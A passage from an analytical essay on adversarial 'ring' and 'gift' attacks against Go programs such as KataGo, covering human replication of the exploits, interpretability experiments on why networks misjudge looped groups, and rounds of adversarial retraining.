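Pelrine's game against KataGo at 100,000 visits shows that the attack depends little on KataGo playing badly from the start. Pelrine had set up the inside group by move 36, and by move 95 had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move also filled the gap in its ring around that group. KataGo's mistakes came after it closed the ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save the stones.

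The attack also worked without perfect play. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's line around the ring was complete by move 141 but full of weak points. The bot could easily have made its own stones safe or captured some of Pelrine's important stones, but it did neither.

Pelrine seems to have adapted the attack to new programs better than the adversary did. When Wang and colleagues ran the adversary against programs it had never trained on, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. Pelrine's games used different numbers of visits, so the win rates aren't directly comparable. An experienced Go player who commented under the post by Gleave and colleagues thought that the adversary had memorised particular sequences for setting up a ring, and that these don't carry over well to a program that plays differently.

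This supports the claim that an exploit people can carry out must work across a broad class of situations. If Pelrine had only memorised some of the adversary's sequences, those sequences should have failed against Leela Zero about as often as the adversary did. Pelrine apparently learned something more general from the records than the adversary had learned, even though the adversary had discovered the attack.

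Wang and colleagues report that players outside their team reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. Tseng and colleagues mention that online players also found new arrangements of rings that KataGo misjudged, which Wu then added to its training. These players were inventing variations, which takes more understanding than copying games.

These cases show that a person can learn the attack, but they provide much less evidence of how reliably people can learn it. Even Pelrine's samples are small. If the games were independent trials, 14 wins out of 15 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 68% to nearly 100%, and 6 out of 9 with a rate from about 30% to 93%. The wins at 100,000 visits and the successes by outside players were reported without a count of attempts.

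Pelrine was also an unusual learner, who had a stake in the result as an author and had analysed the adversary's games in detail for the paper. There is little reason to doubt the wins, since the game records are public, but they are weak evidence of what other players could do. None of these reports follows a group of learners from their first lesson and records who succeeded, how long it took and who gave up. Without that, we can't tell whether most club players could learn the attack or only a few strong ones who prepare carefully.

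### Four attacks of increasing difficulty

In 2024 Pelrine tried to copy several newer attacks by hand. These came from adversaries that Tseng and colleagues had trained against later versions of KataGo, whose training had included ring positions, and against their own program, which used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. Some of the attacks were much harder for a person to carry out than others. The table lists them from easiest to hardest, using results from Tseng and colleagues' paper and a second page of the project's website, *Positional adversarial training*.

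| Attack | The trained adversary's results | Pelrine's results by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ring attack on the vision transformer | Won 78% of games at 65,536 visits | Won at 65,536 visits |
| Big ring attack | Won 56% at 65,536 visits, against a May 2024 KataGo network | Failed twice, then won at 4,096 visits, against a December 2023 network |
| Continuous ring attack | Won 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 | Failed more than 20 times, then won at 512 visits |
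| Gift attack | Won 91% at 512 visits | Won at 1 visit, then failed several times at 256 and 512 |

The vision transformer was the easiest to attack, although it played at about the level of a top professional with those settings. It had never trained on positions chosen to teach it about rings.

The big ring attack is simple to describe because its main feature is a larger ring. Pelrine had to make the inside group big, but not so big that KataGo could invade it or connect the ring to its other stones. Pelrine also gave the surrounding groups plenty of liberties and let KataGo's ring have an eye. The trained adversary didn't need the eye, but having one had seemed to help in some earlier attacks.

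The continuous ring attack takes many more steps. The stones inside the ring have to form a shape in which two cuts separate neighbouring stones. In several failed games, Pelrine got everything into place, but KataGo responded to the threat at the end.

Pelrine used an extra trick in the winning game. Pelrine threatened to cut off a tail of KataGo's stones attached to the ring, with a move that also took away one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the tail, which was reasonable because connecting it would have lost the whole ring. KataGo was still well ahead and could have saved the ring on its next turn by capturing some of the stones inside. Instead it played elsewhere and lost the game. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that the threat worked because capturing the tail was a natural move even for a player who wasn't trying to capture the ring.

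The trained adversary doesn't seem to use this double threat. Tseng and colleagues suggest that it may be exploiting subtle blind spots that are easier to find when it can query KataGo's network, or that it may have a strategy Pelrine missed. If the first explanation is right, Pelrine substituted an ordinary Go tactic for a part of the attack that requires a machine. Calling the continuous attack either human-executable or machine-precision would then be misleading without specifying Pelrine's version or the adversary's.

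Pelrine beat the same KataGo network with the continuous attack in May 2024 and with the big ring attack in July. By July, Pelrine had already lost more than 20 games to that network and worked out how to beat it. Tseng and colleagues take the quick success with the big ring attack as a sign that it is easier, and the fact that it is simpler to describe supports their view. But only one player tried the attacks, and in only one order, so some of the difference could be due to experience.

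### Why the gift attack gets harder

The gift attack relies on a rule called positional superko, not on rings. The rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker begins with a group inside KataGo's territory that should be dead. KataGo then needlessly adds a stone beside one of its own, which gives the attacker two stones to capture. Once they are captured, KataGo needs to take one stone back, but the rule forbids it because that would restore the position from before the gift. The attacker uses the next move to make a second eye, which saves the group.

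KataGo can escape if it has a strong threat elsewhere. Once the attacker answers the threat, the board has changed and the recapture is legal. In the winning game, Pelrine therefore played solidly to leave KataGo few threats. KataGo first offered a gift at move 177, but Pelrine declined it because KataGo still had a threat. Later gifts saved two of Pelrine's groups, and KataGo resigned.

KataGo played that game at 1 visit, where it chooses moves almost directly from its policy. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network needs about 64 visits to play better than any human, so Pelrine's gift attack has not beaten it at a superhuman setting. At 256 and 512 visits, Pelrine easily arranged the stones and kept the rest of the board stable, but KataGo never offered the gift.

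The researchers' explanation is that the attack requires more precision as KataGo searches more. For the attack to work, KataGo has to rate the gift highly enough to play it, but its search mustn't look closely at what follows, because the disaster is only a few moves away. These requirements conflict. If there are valuable moves elsewhere on the board, KataGo will probably play one of them instead of the gift. If there are none, the attacker's best move is to accept the gift, so KataGo's search will probably consider that reply and find the danger. The attacker therefore has to balance the value of moves across the entire board.

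Ring attacks don't require this balance, because the less KataGo searches near the ring, the better for the attacker. The attacker can also make the ring's capture certain many moves before it happens, so that even a deeper search misses the danger. A person can do this by controlling one part of the board.

The explanation is a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how Pelrine's moves affected KataGo's search. But it fits the results. The trained adversary can manage the balance at 512 visits, presumably because it can query KataGo's network. Its win rate also drops sharply above about 1,024 visits.

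The gift attack counts against the idea that exploits people can carry out reveal missing concepts, while those that need machine precision reveal only noise. People understand the attack well enough to explain every step. KataGo's error is also easy to describe, and its network even receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko. Yet a person can carry out the attack when KataGo plays at 1 visit, while at 512 visits, as far as anyone has shown, it requires a machine. The network is the same in both cases, so it has and lacks the same concepts.

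A supporter of the idea could reply that only the network matters and that search merely hides its flaw. The gift attack would then reveal a missing concept just as the ring attack does. This is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that an exploit which needs a machine shows nothing about concepts. Whether a person can carry out the gift attack depends partly on how much KataGo searches, and could also depend on the attacker's skill and practice.

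### What two champions did with the same opponent

By August 2026 the exploit was familiar enough that Ke Jie, a Chinese winner of eight world titles who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, recommended it on a livestream. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 三言财经, reports him saying that people could now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to be stupid. He explained that researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and that people then found they could do the same. The human plays messy moves, and the program follows along and slowly gets worn down. He said that this works even after giving the program nine stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it at the time.

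Ke described this as finding a bug rather than winning through real strength. That fairly describes Pelrine's wins, and the nine-stone figure matches Pelrine's game. But Ke was describing a known method and didn't present new games of his own. His claim about AlphaGo is a guess, though a plausible one because many similar programs share the weakness.

His advice wouldn't work if taken literally. Wang and colleagues tested four simple programs whose play looked as strange as the adversary's. One played random legal moves, one played random moves near the edge, one filled the board in a spiral, and one mirrored its opponent's moves. The edge player won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, largely because White gets bonus points for moving second. None of the four did well once KataGo searched with even 4 visits. The ring attack works because of the position its odd moves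 build, so a player who only copies their strangeness will lose.

三言财经 added that Ke's trick was essentially the same as adversarial examples in image recognition, because AI can only handle the normal human behaviour it has seen. On this view, the two kinds of exploit reveal the same thing. But the comparison is hasty, because strange play alone doesn't defeat KataGo, and computed changes to a picture can be too faint for anyone to see.

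A month before Ke's livestream, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo in a very different way. He lost the first game of a three-game match in Seoul, then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. In both wins, he started with a two-stone handicap, worth around 17 or 18 points. He had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报 (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*.

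Shin planned to protect his lead. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) describes the deciding game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting, in line with a strategy he had revealed beforehand. The result was impressive because professionals had previously done very badly against KataGo with two stones. But Shin won by playing Go well, and the same careful play would have helped him against a strong human.

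In September, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had done so years earlier without a handicap. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more carefully described Shin as the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, although with two stones. The world's best player needed a two-stone start, while a strong amateur using the exploit could give a KataGo bot nine stones and still win. Because that gap comes from the exploit, it does not measure which of them is better at Go.

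Shin's second game also shows why you can't tell from the moves alone whether a player is using an exploit. He opened with the Flying Dagger, which earlier programs used to mishandle. Ryan Li, a professional, had played the same opening against the vision transformer built by Tseng and colleagues. That program went wrong early and never recovered, but it won the next game after Li agreed to avoid the opening. KataGo, however, had trained on a large collection of Flying Dagger variations. Shin chose the opening because it fills a large part of the board quickly, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

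## Edited positions and network activations

KataGo's lost games show that it mishandles large rings, but a game has hundreds of moves and many possible causes of defeat. Researchers can test the cause more directly by changing a stone or two in a position and observing how the network's output changes. They can also examine activations, the numbers the network computes to produce that output.

### Breaking and closing the ring

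It is hard to tell from a single position why KataGo gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues built one by hand in which Black's stones stand in separate columns. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black joins them, and otherwise Black joins any other two. By following this rule, Black eventually captures a large white group and wins. A beginner could do this, but when KataGo plays the position against itself, Black loses 40% of the time. The team suspects that KataGo fails because Black has to reply correctly every time over a long sequence. The position can't confirm this, because it differs from ordinary ones in too many ways at once.

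Wu's tests of rings use closely matched positions instead. He describes three in a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. In the first, a chain surrounds an enemy group and links back to itself. In the other two, stones surround an enemy group just as completely but don't form a closed loop, because a crosscut breaks the ring. A crosscut is a pattern in which two stones of each colour sit diagonally across a small square. KataGo consistently misjudged positions like the first but had no trouble with positions like the other two. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside.

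To see which groups the network got wrong, Wu used its forecast of who will own each point at the end of the game. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) describes this forecast as a value between −1 and +1 for each point, with one player's territory at each extreme. If a group is going to be captured, the forecast should give the points under its stones to the opponent. If it gives them to the group's owner, the network is treating the group as alive.

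Wu watched the forecast while he made or broke connections, filled in eyes, and added or removed liberties. He wrote in RobertJasiek's forum thread that across many positions the big mistake appeared when he added the connection that closed the loop. Surrounding a group wasn't enough to cause it, and neither was changing whether the inside group or its neighbours were alive, as long as the change didn't affect who should win the capturing race.

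The ownership forecast also helps to rule out the possibility that KataGo leaves a ring undefended because its lead is so large that it would win even without the ring. In that case, the forecast would still give the ring's points to the attacker. KataGo doesn't use the forecast to choose its moves, but the forecast comes from the same internal layers as the policy and the value, and the value is also wrong about rings.

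Wang and colleagues published matched pairs of their own. One pair comes from a real game in which a single stone completes the ring. Changing that stone's colour alters the correct score by at most one point and doesn't affect which groups live or die, the liberty counts or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluate the two boards very differently.

These edits are the best evidence that KataGo's error is systematic, since they tie it to one describable feature of the board. They also count against a literal reading of Tseng and colleagues' claim that Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes. Closing a ring changes KataGo's output a great deal, so the network must register something that accompanies the closure, though it lacks a correct way to judge the ring.

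Wu didn't report how many positions he edited or how many exceptions he found. The boundary may be less sharp than his three examples suggest. In some games that the adversary lost, the ring was missing one stone, and the Go expert on Wang's team thought the network probably still treated it as complete. Strong players treat stones as connected when the opponent can't separate them, and a network that has learned to do the same could treat a ring as complete before the last stone is on the board.

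### Counting around a loop

Wu's explanation starts with how these networks process a board. KataGo's network is a stack of layers, each holding a set of numbers for every point. In a convolutional network, the numbers at a point depend only on the previous layer's numbers in the three-by-three square around it. Information therefore crosses the board one step at a time, over dozens of layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. KataGo can also pool information from the whole board in a single step, an improvement Wu describes in an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. But a summary of the whole board doesn't include which stones connect to which, so that information presumably still has to travel along the chain.

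A simple way to count liberties under these conditions is to pass running totals from stone to stone. Suppose a stone receives a total of 3 from the east and 1 from the west, and has one empty point to its north. It passes 4 on to the west and 2 on to the east. The full count at this stone is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 liberties. This works for any chain that branches like a tree, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route.

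On a ring, a liberty's contribution can reach the same stone from both directions and keep circulating. The running total doesn't record where each liberty came from. A commenter on the forum post described the difference as two rules, which can be written as follows.

**Rule 1, which remembers the stones it has visited**

1. Mark one stone in the chain.
2. Mark every stone of the same colour that touches a marked stone, and repeat until there are no more to mark.
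3. List the empty points that touch a marked stone, writing each point down once.
4. The length of the list is the number of liberties.

**Rule 2, which remembers only its last step**

1. Start at one stone and count the empty points next to it.
2. Step to each neighbouring stone of the same colour, except the one you just came from, and count again.
3. Continue until there are no stones left to step to.
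4. Add up the counts, with a deduction where the chain touches the same empty point from several sides.

The rules agree on chains without loops. On a ring, Rule 2 never reaches its stopping point. A network following Rule 2 would still stop, because it has a fixed number of layers, but its total would be too large.

Here is a toy example, invented to show the arithmetic and not taken from KataGo. Sixteen black stones form the border of a five-by-five square. White stones fill the inside except for the centre point, which touches only white stones. Outside, White has filled all but five of the points next to the ring, and each of those five touches a different black stone. The ring therefore has five liberties. (Black could capture the white stones inside by playing in the centre, but the example is only about counting.)

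The ring's stones are numbered clockwise from 1 to 16, with stone 16 in the top left corner, and the liberties are next to stones 3, 6, 7, 11 and 14. The calculation adds the totals that reach stone 1 from both directions, first with the full ring and then with a white stone in place of stone 16. Because stone 16 is at a corner, replacing it makes a crosscut. This opens the ring, but the white stones inside are still cut off from those outside, and Black's chain still has exactly five liberties.

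| Steps of passing in each direction | Count at stone 1, closed ring | Count at stone 1, broken ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 16 | 10 | 5 |
| 32 | 20 | 5 |
| 48 | 30 | 5 |

With the ring closed, the liberty count is correct after eight steps but then keeps growing by ten with every full lap. With the ring broken, it reaches five and stays there. A group with 30 liberties would look as if it could win almost any capturing race, while a group with five might need defending immediately.

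A real network wouldn't produce such tidy numbers, because each layer learns its own way of passing information on. Training could also teach it to handle loops, but Wu thinks a correct method would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn. Large threatened rings are so rare that the network would gain little from learning it. Small rings cause no trouble, since a few layers can cover the whole shape and every game contains plenty of examples.

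Wu was more than 70% confident in a fairly broad claim, that convolutional networks combined with scarce data are the main reason for the problem, even if the details of the counting explanation are wrong. The commenter who wrote out the two rules offered Rule 2 as a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

### Liberties or eyes

According to Wu's 2019 paper, the information KataGo's network receives about each point includes whether a stone there belongs to a chain with exactly one, two or three liberties. An ordinary program calculates this correctly, even for rings, so the network doesn't have to count every liberty itself. The toy ring has five liberties and wouldn't be marked, so KataGo could still overcount them. But in many lost games KataGo remained confident until a move before the capture, when the ring must have had very few liberties left. By then the network was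 receiving the correct count and still treating the ring as safe.

Miscounted eyes would fit this better. Wu argued for studying them in a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du's 2023 study of Leela Zero's network. He had seen exactly the same misjudgement with eyes as with liberties. If a network passes a partial count of eyes around a loop, it could count one eye as two or more. A group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, even if those eyes are its only two liberties. If the network had overcounted the eyes, a mark showing two liberties would therefore not be expected to change its output.

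An inflated liberty count has less predictable effects. A surrounded group with no eyes will die no matter how many liberties it has if all the groups around it are permanently alive. Wu therefore expected researchers to find a miscount of eyes easier to trace, where the network only needs to count to two.

Wu also doubted that these networks count literal liberties. Strong players care more about what he calls fighting liberties, roughly the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. For example, if a group has two empty points left, one of which is an eye, and the opponent must make a protective connection before filling the other, the capture takes three moves, so the group has three fighting liberties. The number can also depend on which enemy group the group is fighting. He thought a network would probably end up with "a bunch of heuristics on top of heuristics"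 that work almost all the time. People had already found positions in which Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture.

The adversary's earlier attack on large groups that were short of liberties supports this more complicated explanation, because most of those groups weren't loops. KataGo often lost by filling one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, which let the adversary capture both. So loops may be the most exploitable case of a wider difficulty KataGo has with large groups.

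In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives another rule of thumb that fails on loops. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls at least two of them, the eye is normally false, meaning the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it in. But a group that forms a loop can survive with two eyes that look false, because the stones on either side of one eye are also joined through the other, so the opponent can't capture them separately. Players call this shape a two-headed dragon.

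The ring attack works because KataGo overrates the ring. Applying the diagonal rule to a two-headed dragon would make a network underrate it, so the rule can't explain the attack. It does suggest that loops break more than one of the shortcuts a network might learn. Wu says in the same interview that people aren't entirely sure why networks make this kind of mistake.

### Two channels in layer 26

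To find the mistake inside KataGo, Wang and colleagues ran the network without search on matched positions and compared its activations layer by layer. Each layer they examined has 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board.

They used four pairs of positions:

- a simple board built by hand, with a dead ring that was either closed or broken
- a position from a person's game against KataGo, with the same contrast
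- a position based on one of the adversary's games, in which the ring was alive and either complete or one stone short
- a control pair, in which the ring was already broken and the changed stone made no difference to it.

The two boards in the pair from the person's game differ by one stone, and their activations were fairly similar at layer 25. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board. The researchers labelled the two clearest M4 and K15, after their places in a picture of the layer. The same channels stood out in the handmade pair and, more faintly, in the pair with the living ring. They didn't stand out in the control pair, so a changed stone alone doesn't explain the difference.

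The researchers also compared nine versions of KataGo on a single ring position. The last two, which had trained on examples of rings, differed little from the main version up to about layer 11, but the differences became pronounced around layer 21. At layer 26, the newest version differed from the main one in the same channels that changed when the researchers broke the ring. So training on rings and breaking a ring had similar effects on this layer.

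The mistake may begin before layer 26. Wang and colleagues point out that the versions had already diverged several layers earlier, and that the channels may be where the problem shows most strongly. The result could also have a less interesting explanation, which is that the channels track who is winning. KataGo evaluates the closed and broken rings very differently, so such channels would differ too, probably over the whole board. They would also differ less when the ring was alive anyway, and not at all in the control pair. The experiment can't distinguish a channel that responds to rings from one that responds to the mistaken evaluation they cause.

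The researchers could test the role of those channels by running KataGo on the closed ring, replacing the numbers in M4 and K15 with those from the broken ring, and checking whether the ownership forecast becomes correct. If it did, that would show that the channels at least carry the error to the output. Wang and colleagues suggest the layer as a target for such interventions but don't report trying one. Their study shows that the network distinguishes closed rings from broken ones internally, but not how that difference affects its moves.

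### The same mistake in other programs

Wu found the same misjudgement in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, whose move probabilities and winning estimates were both badly wrong, so a programming error in KataGo can't explain it. A member of Wang's team pointed to a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which two commercial programs, Golaxy and FineArt, also misjudge ring positions. Leela Zero receives only the positions of the stones and whose turn it is, while KataGo also receives marks for liberties. Both programs make the mistake, so the marks neither cause nor prevent it.

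The adversary won only a few percent of its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but Wu thinks those programs understand rings no better. To win, an attacker has to steer a program into building the ring, and how easy that is depends on the moves the program prefers. For example, a program that tries to win by as many points as possible tends to ignore more of the attacker's moves, which makes it easier to exploit. Testing a prepared position removes these differences, and the programs then make the same mistake.

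*Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research, notes that the first programs known to fall to ring attacks were all convolutional. That fitted Wu's explanation, although he had said he had no idea whether a different design would do better. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer, which isn't convolutional, later also fell to ring attacks, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Scarce data and training through self-play remain possible causes, and the double-counting explanation may still be right for the convolutional programs.

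### Guesswork about a black box

Wu had written that all these programs share a "misgeneralization" about which groups live and die. RobertJasiek, who had started the forum thread, asked how anyone could know that. He asked whether Wu had shown that the program was aware of groups, that it generalised about them, or what the faulty generalisation was. He objected that nobody had examined the network's internals to find such concepts, so the claim seemed to be "all black box and guessed interpretation".

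Wu agreed that his account wasn't proven, but he gave several reasons for thinking it was right at a high level. Researchers have studied the internal activations of image networks in detail, and Go networks use the same kinds of layers. Because those layers work locally, information about eyes and liberties has to spread across the board step by step. A colleague had also done some unpublished exploration of KataGo's activations. Wu's other evidence was the ownership forecasts and his controlled edits.

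Wu also had evidence from small networks he had trained years earlier. Some had too few layers for information to cross the whole board. When a large chain had two eyes at one end, these networks predicted that the stones near the eyes would live, but their predictions became less certain further along the chain, even though a chain lives or dies as a whole. Wu could see from this how far information about the eyes had travelled.

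That observation supports part of his explanation, since it shows information about eyes spreading along a chain in steps. It doesn't show the information going round a ring and adding to itself. Someone could test that by training networks of different depths and checking whether the overestimate appears only in those with enough layers for a signal to go all the way round the ring.

Jasiek's objection is strong against any detailed account of the mechanism, including Rule 2, but much weaker against the edits. An experimenter can establish that closing the loop causes the mistake without knowing how the network works inside, just as a doctor can establish that a food causes a rash without knowing the chemistry. The edits are also enough for the behavioural sense of "concept", but Jasiek's question about whether the program is "aware" of groups concerns the representational and causal senses,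 which require looking inside the network.

### Concepts that a network holds but doesn't use

The usual tool for finding a concept inside a network is a probe, a small program trained to predict from the activations whether the concept applies. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) trained linear probes on two Go networks to predict which Go terms appeared in people's comments on positions. The probes could predict terms such as *atari*, which means that a chain has one liberty left, to a meaningful degree, especially from the later layers. Information related to human Go concepts is therefore readable in such networks, but the probes don't show whether the networks use it to choose moves. A concept that is readable in ordinary positions might also still fail on a ring.

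In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) compared what probes could read from a program trained by self-play on Hex with what the program did. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The researchers tested nine patterns that human players learn. Because a probe might learn a pattern itself instead of reading it from the program, they trained a second probe on boards whose cells they had rearranged in a fixed way. These boards contained the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns. They counted only how much better the first probe did than the second.

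For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues also built positions that the program could win only by using the pattern. By the end of training, the program could use all the patterns that help a player connect. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. The probes detected dead cells less accurately, and the program made a pointless move in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it may not have learned to avoid such moves because they often do no harm. That explanation doesn't apply to KataGo, which loses the game when it ignores a ring.

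Early in training, the Hex program began to pass the tests before the probes improved. Apparently the search was finding the right moves, and the network learned the patterns only later, by imitating the search. A program can therefore act correctly on a concept before a probe can find it in the network. A probe can also find a concept that the program doesn't act on correctly, although the Hex study didn't test whether the information its probes found caused any of the moves.

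The clearest case of unused knowledge comes from chess. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero's network without search. They fed each layer's activations directly into the final stage to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer, but later layers replaced that move with another. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". In 87.3% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move.

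Earlier work had found that this network represents future moves and uses them to choose its next move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated those tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as usual, but that the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they pushed the activations away from that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had forgotten. So a missed checkmate in one of those puzzles would have been poor evidence that the network couldn't find it.

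KataGo could in principle evaluate a ring correctly in its middle layers and lose the answer later, but its failure looks different from the chess network's. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's winning estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so one output was wrong and another was right. With rings, KataGo's move choice, winning estimate and ownership forecast are all wrong. If KataGo overrides a correct evaluation, it must do so before the network splits into those outputs. Reading out its answer at each layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did for chess, could test this.

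A mechanism that works in familiar positions might also be inactive in unusual ones. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* reports that the same chess network can process information up to seven moves ahead, but that its look-ahead varies considerably with the position. So if researchers found that KataGo uses a sound method for judging groups in ordinary games, that wouldn't prove the method was active when a ring appeared.

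Du's study of Leela Zero is the closest to the experiment needed for rings. It looks at ladders, in which one player chases a chain diagonally across the board, leaving it with one liberty after each move. The chain escapes if it runs into a friendly stone, called a ladder breaker. Du made 50 pairs of boards, with a breaker on one board in each pair and not on the other. Leela Zero typically gave the move that continues the chase a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

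Du then ran the network on a board without a breaker while replacing some of its activations with those from the matching board that had one. Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full effect, while the next most influential channel produced 15.7%. Channel 118 meets the causal standard because changing it changes the network's judgement of the ladder.

Yet the channel only partly matches the human concept. When Du moved a stone so that the board no longer had a ladder, channel 118 barely changed, although the network's preferred moves changed completely. The channel seems to indicate a stone that would break a ladder if there were one, and other parts of the network must detect whether there is. It also covers only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, though preliminary work found similar channels for the others. Leela Zero apparently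 uses several detectors for a single idea that beginners learn in minutes, and they work well enough on common ladders.

Something similar could be true of rings. The network could have information about loops, eyes and liberties but combine it wrongly. Du wrote under the forum post that one group of trainees had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but hadn't got very far. Du still thought it was "likely not that hard" to get a rough idea of why the ring attack works. More recent work on Go has pursued other questions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* uses KataGo's ownership forecasts to measure how unsettled a position is, while *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) explains play through recurring patterns. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to trace how a Go network evaluates a ring.

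## Whether training on examples removes the failure

If KataGo misjudges large rings only because its training games contained so few of them, training on some examples should fix the problem, even for rings it hasn't seen. If it learned a rule that is wrong for rings, the examples might only teach it exceptions to that rule. It would then handle rings close to the examples, but an attacker could win again by changing the ring a little.

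The results don't clearly show whether KataGo had too few examples or had learned a wrong rule. Both could be true, since a shortage of examples is probably why a network would learn a wrong rule. Enough examples might also replace that rule altogether. A network partway through that change would still handle some positions wrongly, and trained adversaries are very good at finding them.

### KataGo's own remedy

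From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was already under way. In a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu called this a "very early experiment" and explained that even when a large ring comes up in a natural game, it often survives because it happens to have enough liberties or eyes, so the wrong rule still gives the right answer. Professional games contain too few rings to train on, but the adversary made it easy to produce more.

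Wu later added ring positions that online players had found, and the share of games that began from prepared positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. According to KataGo's training website, the current training run produced about 106 million games between November 2020 and November 2026, or roughly 340,000 a week. At that average pace, even 0.08% of the games between December 2022 and May 2024 would be about 20,000 games, while a novice needs only a short explanation to defend against the attack.

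The examples had an effect. Two months in, Wu reported that KataGo's move probabilities and winning estimates had shifted dramatically for many ring positions, in a comment on the forum post about beating KataGo (originally titled *Go has been un-solved*). Each new network was still improving on the last, though some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others.

Wu described the order of learning in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on the Online-Go forum. In one test position, White could kill a black ring by playing inside its large eye. After about 21 successive networks had trained on rings, KataGo still gave that move a very low probability. The next network showed the first hint of learning it. According to Wu, the earlier networks first had to learn what comes after the move. White has to keep filling liberties, play back inside after Black captures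 three stones, and treat the ring as killable throughout.

This order follows from how KataGo trains. If the network still evaluates the ring as safe two moves later, the search doesn't favor the killing move, so the policy can't learn it from the search. Once the network evaluates those later positions correctly, a few visits are enough to show that the move works, and the policy starts to learn it. The network can then learn the move before that one in the same way.

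Learning therefore spreads backwards from the final capture. This probably helps attackers, because they try to make the capture certain many moves in advance, in positions that the extra training has had the least time to affect.

### New attacks on the retrained networks

KataGo learned to handle the original attack. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research project's website, reports that the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games, even without search. Memorising whole-board positions would have helped little in those games, so the network had learned something that covered at least a family of similar rings.

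The researchers then continued training the adversary, this time against the new network. The adversary began winning again after moving the ring from a corner to the middle of one side of the board. The researchers later did the same with networks from December 2023 and May 2024. In between, Wu added positions from the attacks on the December network to KataGo's training, but the next adversary beat the May network with a bigger, oblong ring.

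| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search | Adversary's total training | Training added for this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 13% | 4.5% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 13% | 3.3% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% | 0.7% |

The last two columns give computation as a share of the computation used to train that KataGo network. The final column is calculated from Tseng and colleagues' figures and excludes the training of the older ring adversary that each new one started from.

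The adversary's win rate rose from one network to the next, even though each network had trained on more rings than the last. This doesn't prove that KataGo was getting worse at rings, because the adversaries differed, the researchers changed how quickly they raised the difficulty during training, and the 17.5% comes from only 40 games. But the table shows no sign that the weakness was going away, and finding a new variant took less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

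### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's remedy used rings in a tiny fraction of its training games. Tseng and colleagues used a much larger share. Starting from the undefended June 2022 network, they had it play 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. Then they trained the adversary against the improved network until the adversary won most of its games at a chosen number of visits or used up its computing budget. They repeated these two steps for nine rounds.

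Each new version of the program quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, although the adversary played poor Go. The last adversary then won 59% of its games against the final program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. That adversary had used 26% as much computation as the program, counting all the earlier rounds on both sides.

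A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* had predicted that such training might go in cycles. A network that can't recognise rings in general might learn to guard against them in the top left corner, lose to one in the top right, then learn to guard that corner and forget the first. The ring that moved from a corner to a side fits the first part of this prediction. The programs in the nine-round experiment, however, didn't forget. Later versions lost to new variants but still beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because their training data still included games from every round.

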